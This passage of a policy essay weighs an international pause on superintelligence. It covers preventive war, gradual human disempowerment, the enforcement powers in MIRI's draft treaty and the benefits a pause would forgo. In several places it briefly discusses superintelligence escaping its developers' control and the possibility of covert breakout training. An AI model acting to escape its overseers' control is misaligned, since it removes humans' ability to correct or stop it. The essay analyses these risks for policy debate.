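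The likelihood of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) offers a framework for judging the risk. According to a RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

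*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Without concrete evidence, policymakers would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they might be unable to destroy a rival's programme. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's first strike. But it adds that unfounded fears could still make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

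Campaigners for a pause therefore have to be careful about what they persuade leaders to believe. Leaders who think that superintelligence is close and that its builder will control it have a reason to attack. If they instead expect the builder to lose control, they have a reason to negotiate a pause, but may still attack if the talks fail.

If both governments stopped and trusted the checks, neither would have to fear an imminent superintelligence. The fear would return as soon as one suspected the other of cheating. A government with a million H100-equivalents could repeat Astra's training in about two weeks, so its rival might have only days to decide whether an odd reading from a data centre meant a fault or a breakout. A longer breakout time would reduce the danger of war by leaving more time to investigate.

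Other proposals aim to prevent war without a pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state developing advanced AI show its rivals that it would not use it against them. The rivals might not need to be fully convinced, since even somewhat greater confidence could keep them from going to war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure and institutions more resilient, without disrupting American progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors restraint and resilience over a system in which great powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects. The US government would find these ideas easier to accept than a pause, but they would not stop a superintelligence from escaping its builder's control.

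### Work and the gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a catastrophe in which nobody seizes power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose business to those that don't. AI also produces more of the culture people read and watch, and does more government work. Institutions serve people today partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As that need shrinks, people lose the means to correct institutions that neglect them, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

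*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, compares a government that collected most of its income from AI to countries that live on oil revenue. Such a government would have less reason to look after its citizens. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was one long before it found oil. This supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes before governments stop depending on workers. A pause would give governments more time to do so.

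*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause would interrupt that progress, so people would keep the work that existing models can't do, and some bargaining power with it. Lifland estimates that the automation of nearly all white-collar work is still in the future, so a pause that held capabilities near today's level would probably prevent unemployment on that scale.

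During a pause, employers could still automate much more work with existing models. Suppose these models could do 25 per cent of a country's office work, but employers use them for only 5 per cent. A pause would hold the 25 per cent roughly steady, apart from gains from better methods and tools, but the amount of work AI does could still grow fivefold. The hardwired pause could speed up that growth by making inference cheaper.

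Employers are often slow to adopt a new technology because they have to reorganise work around it. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and about half by 1920. Companies can adopt AI faster than they could rewire a factory, but they still have to decide what to trust it with, as banks are doing when they restrict their AI agents' access. A ten-year pause would give companies time to make those decisions and cut jobs, using only the models of 2026.

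AI can take over some of people's tasks without reducing the number of jobs. If AI makes accountants twice as productive, their clients may buy more accounting, or the accountants may move to other work. A pause that kept AI's abilities fixed would make moving easier, because workers could retrain with less risk that AI would soon be able to do the new job too.

People could lose some influence without anyone losing a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want, and existing models are enough to start that drift.

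### The powers needed to enforce a pause

Under MIRI's draft, every member country would have an agency that tracked researchers whose work was close to the banned research and punished anyone who carried out that research. A repressive government could use such an agency against a critic who happened to work in computing. The draft would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

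The council, initially just the United States and China, would also have lasting power over the treaty's other members. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations and change the treaty without their consent. The draft allows devices that would let the council switch off members' chips remotely. The United States and China would both have to agree before using them, which gives each a veto that other members lack. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it gave up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them.

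The hardwired pause relies less on supervising researchers. But if the new chips ran only approved models, the people who approved them would decide which models everyone else could use. An authoritarian government might approve only those that repeated its propaganda.

Armed enforcement is the most dangerous power. Article XII would let any member sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The draft assumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits has this aim, and 100,000 H100s can pass the limit for new models in under three hours. Force would have to be proportionate and, if possible, a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably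 block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but seven countries besides the United States and China do. If one of them stayed outside the treaty and began a prohibited run, an airstrike could lead to nuclear war. Under the draft, members are not to treat such attacks as provocations, but that would not bind a country that had never signed. If the coalition held back, other governments would learn that nuclear weapons protect an AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless as hard to imagine. That makes war over the present race seem less likely, but it also makes MIRI's threat of force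 less credible.

### Is the present course worse?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. But they argue, as they do about research bans, that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" because the few people who controlled superintelligence could rule permanently. They say a pause would prevent this and give governments time to build better institutions.

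That reply assumes that the superintelligence would obey its owners. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, and nobody could become a dictator by using a superintelligence that obeys no one. So their main reason for accepting the new powers has to be the risk of extinction. Forethought better supports the claim about authoritarianism, because its scenarios require AI that surpasses top experts but not necessarily superintelligence.

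MIRI's own ratings only partly support the reply. In a research agenda, MIRI compared four courses governments might take. "Bad lock-in" here means a permanent harmful outcome, such as an entrenched dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | High | High | High |
| Light regulation, close to present policy | High | Mid | Mid |
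| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Mid | High | Mid |

MIRI gives a halt the same rating for lock-in as light regulation. It could answer that light regulation won't last, since it expects governments to take a larger role as AI becomes strategically important. If that led to an American national project, a halt would be safer. The rating scale also has only three grades, too few to show a modest difference. The low rating for war seems to assume that nearly every country joins. If a powerful country didn't, the coalition would depend on threats of sabotage against it, which MIRI rates as high risk for war.

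How a pause ended would also affect who held power afterwards. MIRI lists a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending one. Forethought considers coups significantly more likely when only one project is at the frontier, and advises governments to avoid centralising AI unless reducing other risks requires it. If the monitored project had no competitors, whoever captured it could gain the power that the treaty was meant to deny everyone.

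Governments could reduce these dangers by limiting inspections to chips and known companies, requiring court approval before officials question a researcher, and making the agency's powers expire unless legislators renew them. Each limit would make cheating somewhat easier. Renewal votes would also give opponents regular chances to end the pause.

### The benefits people would forgo

Barnett and colleagues write that a halt must be designed to preserve AI's benefits and to let governments lift it once development is safe. MIRI's draft would preserve benefits partly through its exceptions for specialised research and medical technology. Some valuable models are also small enough to train without approval. By a rough estimate, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, less than a third of the approval threshold.

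The larger loss would come from pausing general-purpose models. A successor to Astra might help with many diseases at once by reading research papers, planning experiments and analysing the results. An exemption for medical technology would be hard to apply to such a model, because the same abilities could speed up AI research.

A crude calculation shows what a pause would have to achieve to justify this cost. Suppose better models would save a million lives a year, and a ten-year pause delayed them by ten years. That would cost ten million lives. In a world of about eight billion people, the pause would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by

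10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks ten years of research could halve it, would judge the benefit of a pause to be many times greater than the harm. Someone who expects developers to resume with the same methods and face the same danger ten years later would not think the pause worthwhile, because patients would have died during the delay without any reduction in the risk. Governments could reduce the harm by giving medical researchers cheap access to existing models and to chips that companies no longer need for training.
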